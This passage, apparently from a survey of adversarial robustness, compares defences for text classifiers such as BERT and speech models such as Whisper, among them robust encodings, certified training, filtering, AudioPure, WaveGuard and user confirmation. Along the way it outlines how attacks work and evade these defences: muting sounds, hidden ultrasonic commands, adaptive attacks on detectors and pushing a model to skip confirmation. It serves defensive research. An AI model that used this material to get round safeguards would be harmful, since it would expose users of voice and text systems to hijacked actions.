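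The grouping is based on shared typos. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so a program that receives "aut" can't tell which word the writer meant, but it doesn't need to if both words have the same code. However, grouping every pair of words that share a typo also puts words together that have no typo in common, because a chain of other words links them. The classifier then loses distinctions it needs.

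To balance the two aims, the program starts with each word in its own group and keeps merging pairs as long as this raises

$$\gamma \times \text{fidelity} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{stability}$$

Fidelity is high when common words keep separate codes, and stability is high when a word's typos map to few different codes. The researchers set *γ* to 0.3. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most common of them.

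With so few codes, a program can check every possible attack. Suppose that, across all permitted typos, eight words in a ten-word review have one possible code each, one word has two and one has three. The classifier can then receive only 2 × 3 = 6 different inputs, even if the review has millions of misspelled versions. If it classifies all six correctly, no permitted typo can cause an error. For 66% of the film reviews, only one input was possible.

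| System | No attack, six-task average | Typos in any or all words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% or less |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% or less |
| BERT with spelling correction | 78.2% | 35.3% or less |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The encodings lowered accuracy on ordinary text by about ten percentage points. The loss was smallest on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (from 87.7% to 83.8%) and largest on judging whether one sentence follows from another (from 84.6% to 69.1%), a task that presumably depends more on exact wording.

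The guarantee covers typos made with ordinary letters inside a word, but not homoglyphs, spaces in the middle of a word or changed first letters, so a filter would still need to clean the characters first.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. In its ideal form, it looks for model weights *θ* that do well on the worst permitted version of each training text:

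$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *B*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the set of permitted changes to text *x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its correct label and *L* is the loss. Finding the worst version is usually too slow, so researchers use an attack to approximate it.

The 2025 survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes two ways to train models to handle misspellings. In the black-box approach, researchers generate misspelled texts and add them to the training data. In the white-box approach, they build the attack into the loss. For example, they can shift the model's input in the direction that most increases the error and train the model to resist that shift, without generating any misspelled text.

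In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training did little to make BERT more robust to misspellings. The models had low error on the training texts, so they had evidently learned those examples, but they performed poorly on misspellings of words that hadn't been attacked in training. A spelling corrector is trained more directly, because its training data pair each misspelling with the correct word.

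Defences against invisible characters and homoglyphs had similarly limited success. Khan and P found that training Laya on attacked texts cut the success rate of a group of edits not used in training, mostly Unicode tricks, only from 25% to 20%. Salman and colleagues found that their spam filters almost completely resisted edits similar to those used in training, but remained weak against homoglyphs when trained only on other edits. They got better results by flagging a message when even a minority of several different classifiers labelled it as spam, though this also flagged more legitimate messages.

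### Proving that no permitted swap works

Certified training aims to produce a classifier that provably resists every permitted change to a text. It calculates the range of outputs the classifier could give across all the changed versions, instead of testing each one. Robin Jia and colleagues applied it to word swaps in 2019, and other researchers applied it to character swaps.

Suppose an attacker may replace the word "good" in a film review with "decent" or "fine". A tiny model represents each word by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and then calculates 2*a* − *b*.

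| Word | *a* | *b* | 2*a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| decent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| fine | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Across the three words, *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, so the result can't be lower than 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the rest of the review adds −0.4 and the model classifies any total above zero as positive, no permitted swap can change the label, because the total is at least 0.1.

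If the rest of the review adds −0.6 instead, the lower limit is −0.1 and the proof fails. Yet the review is safe, because the worst actual word gives 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The lower limit is based on a word with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.3, which doesn't exist.

For any step that multiplies inputs *x*<sub>i</sub> by weights *w*<sub>i</sub> and adds a constant *c*, the lower limit is

$$\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,\text{low}(x_i) + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,\text{high}(x_i) + c$$

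To compute the upper limit, a program swaps the low and high values it used for the lower limit. It passes the resulting ranges from layer to layer until it reaches the scores for the labels. Ten replaceable words with three options each give 59,049 versions of a text, but the program covers them all in one pass through the network. In certified training, researchers also adjust the weights to keep the ranges narrow.

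Each layer adds slack, as in the example, so the ranges widen as a network gets deeper. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the resulting limits were useless for BERT. Certified models therefore had to be small. One small network kept 74.9% accuracy on short film reviews against any three character substitutions. BERT with robust encodings classified 80.7% of the reviews correctly under the worst permitted typos, which was higher than the small network's accuracy without an attack. Ordinary BERT reached 93.8% without an attack.

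### Filtering and compressing sound

The simplest defences for speech recognition remove parts of the signal that people barely need. A low-pass filter weakens high frequencies. The Butterworth filter that Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested multiplies each frequency *f* by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^{10}}}$$

where *f*<sub>c</sub> is the cut-off frequency. With a cut-off of 6,500 hertz, a 3,000-hertz tone passes almost unchanged, while an 8,000-hertz tone, the highest that a recording with 16,000 samples a second can hold, keeps about a third of its strength.

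In this August 2025 study, Wong and Shen attacked a tiny English-only version of Whisper with a muting sound like that of Raina and colleagues. They measured how much of the attack's effect remained under each defence. For instance, if the sound raised the error rate by 60 points without a filter and by 12 points with one, the attack would keep 20% of its effect. The filter worked best with cut-offs between 6,500 and 7,000 hertz.

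Mu-law compression, which telephone systems use to store each sample in 8 bits instead of 16, didn't weaken the attack. It converts a sample *x* between −1 and 1 to

$$\text{sign}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+255|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

Mu-law gives quiet sounds more of the 256 available levels than even spacing would. Wong and Shen had limited their sound to an amplitude of 0.005, which the formula turns into about 0.15, so the sound still has about 19 levels on either side of zero. With evenly spaced levels it would have had at most one, so the choice of mu-law may be why the attack still worked.

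Wong and Shen ran most tests only once and used a fixed attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it in every step of the search, much as Protopopov included simulated rooms and cheap loudspeakers.

### Adding noise and rebuilding speech

Randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote. For a classifier with two labels, a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) guarantees the winning label against any perturbation with a total size below

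$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is the winning label's share of the votes over all possible noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If *σ* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.9, then *R* is about 0.0128. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 16,000 samples in a second of sound, each sample can change by only 0.0001, a fiftieth of Wong and Shen's limit. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the speech harder to recognise.

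Transcripts are harder to vote on than labels, since noisy copies of a long sentence may all give slightly different text. A system can align the transcripts and vote word by word, but the guarantee for labels doesn't directly apply.

Purification with a diffusion model, as in the defence AudioPure, also begins by adding noise. It turns each sample *x* into

$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

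where *ε* is random noise and *ᾱ* controls how much of the original remains. With an *ᾱ* of 0.9999, the noise has a typical size of 0.01. That would drown a perturbation of 0.002 but leave speech with an amplitude of 0.3 clear. A network trained to remove noise from speech then rebuilds the recording. Ideally it restores the voice and not the perturbation, because the perturbation doesn't resemble anything in its training data.

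*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) compared several of these defences on Whisper-small. The table gives the word error rate on English audiobooks, so lower is better for the defender. The first two attacks add noise to the recording, and the last column shows results for the paper's own attack on speech features.

| Defence | No attack | Noise from repeated small steps | Noise designed to transfer | Muting sound | Altered features |
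|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| Voting | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 5.9–6.1% | 67.2–71.3% |

Adversarial training and AudioPure nearly cancelled the effects of the muting sound and of noise built up in repeated small steps. But noise designed to transfer between models still caused errors in 30% or more of the words, and altering features did almost as much damage with most of the defences as without them.

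The researchers prepared every attack on the undefended Whisper-small and didn't adjust it to any defence. The high error rates in the last column are therefore due to the attack not fitting the defences' assumption of added noise. An attacker who optimized directly against AudioPure or an adversarially trained model might cause higher error rates, so even the low rates in the table are weak evidence that the defences would work against such an attacker.

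The paper's results on Chinese speech are less clear. With AudioPure in place, the share of wrong characters was 27.7% for unaltered recordings but 6.0% for recordings with the muting sound. An attack seems unlikely to improve the transcripts that much, so one of the figures may be wrong.

### Detecting altered recordings

The original WaveGuard detects attacks rather than removing them. It transcribes a recording, distorts it slightly, transcribes it again and compares the two texts. The distortions include rounding the samples, changing the sampling rate and filtering. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times. But if an attacker has altered a recording of "good morning all" to be transcribed as "open the door", the second transcription may return to "good morning all", because the perturbation depends on fine details that the distortion destroys.

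The method needs a threshold for how much the transcript may change under distortion. If a distortion changes "open the door" to "often the door", two edits in 13 characters give a difference of about 15%, which could easily happen with mumbled speech that contains no attack. A low threshold rejects such recordings, and a high one lets through attacks that survive the distortion.

Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard to audio-language models, the targets of their AudioHijack attack. These models answer freely instead of transcribing, so they compared the models' output probabilities before and after each distortion. They measured the chance that a recording altered by the attack would look more suspicious than an unaltered one, where guessing gives 0.5. All four distortions scored below 0.6, perhaps because they don't remove a perturbation shaped like an echo.

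Hiding part of the sound from the model worked better, with scores of 0.71 to 0.85. But at the threshold where the rates of false alarms and missed attacks were equal, both were still 21% to 36%.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the model itself as a defence. Adding examples of attacks to its instructions lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Prompting it to check its answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of unaltered recordings. This check missed nearly all the attacks that produced a refusal or a reply that nothing could be heard, because such answers look normal. A detector based on the model's attention caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% when the attacker adapted to it.

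### Limits on the whole system

Some attacks are easier to stop outside the model. A software filter can't remove an ultrasonic command, because the microphone has already converted it into audible frequencies. The defence has to keep ultrasound from reaching the parts of the microphone and its circuits that cause the conversion.

Software could instead look for traces of the conversion. The microphone's output contains the voice signal *m* and also its square. If the voice includes tones of amplitude *a* at 400 and 430 hertz, squaring produces a new tone at the difference between them:

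$$2a^2\cos(2\pi\,400t)\cos(2\pi\,430t) = a^2\big[\cos(2\pi\,30t)+\cos(2\pi\,830t)\big]$$

Ordinary speech has very little energy at 30 hertz, so a rumble there that rises and falls with the words would be suspicious. The rumble is *a*/2 times as strong as each of the original tones, or a quarter as strong when *a* is 0.5. An attacker can weaken the rumble by lowering *a*, but that also makes the command fainter.

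Speaker verification turns a voice into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored list for the owner. Requiring a closer match rejects more strangers, but it also rejects the owner more often, for example when the owner has a cold. In the tests on Siri and newer phones, some other voices still passed, including imitations of the owner's. Verification also does not stop AudioHijack, which controls the model's answer without needing anyone's voice.

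Asking the user to confirm an action can stop an attack that the system hasn't recognised. Voxtral Mini often asked for confirmation during AudioHijack's calendar attack, which succeeded less often on it than on the two other models. But this step was left to the model, so an attacker could try to make it skip the step. A confirmation rule in the surrounding software, outside the model's control, would be more reliable.

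Someone who can play hidden commands to a smart speaker might also be able to answer a spoken confirmation with a hidden "yes", whereas a tap on a phone requires the owner. But frequent requests for confirmation are annoying, and people may start approving them without reading.

For email and text messages, the corresponding safeguards are checks on the sender and the links, like those that caught nearly all the messages in the 2026 loan campaign.

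### How the defences compare

The costs in the table come from different tasks and models, so they show rough sizes and not a ranking.

| Defence | What it stopped in tests | Cost without an attack | Test by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning characters | Invisible characters and listed look-alikes | Small for English; can damage other scripts and emoji | None, but unfamiliar edits often got past a narrow program |
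| Reading text as an image | Edits that don't change the displayed text | An extra model | Yes; accent marks cut accuracy to 31.8% |
| Spelling correction | Most single typos inside words | 2 points on reviews, 5 on sentence pairs | Yes; 35.3% or less with typos in any or all words |
| Robust encodings | Typos inside any or all words | 10 points | Exact check of permitted typos; 71.3% |
| Adversarial training, text | Mainly edits like those in training | About 1 point | Yes; 47.0% after one typo |
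| Certified training | Every change on a fixed list | Limited to small, less accurate models | A proof covers every listed change |
| Low-pass filter | The muting sound and some added noise | 2 points of word error rate | None |
| AudioPure | The muting sound and some added noise | 1 point of word error rate | None |
| Adversarial training, speech | The muting sound and some added noise | 1 point of word error rate | None |
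| Confirmation by the user | Actions the user refuses | The user's time and attention | None |
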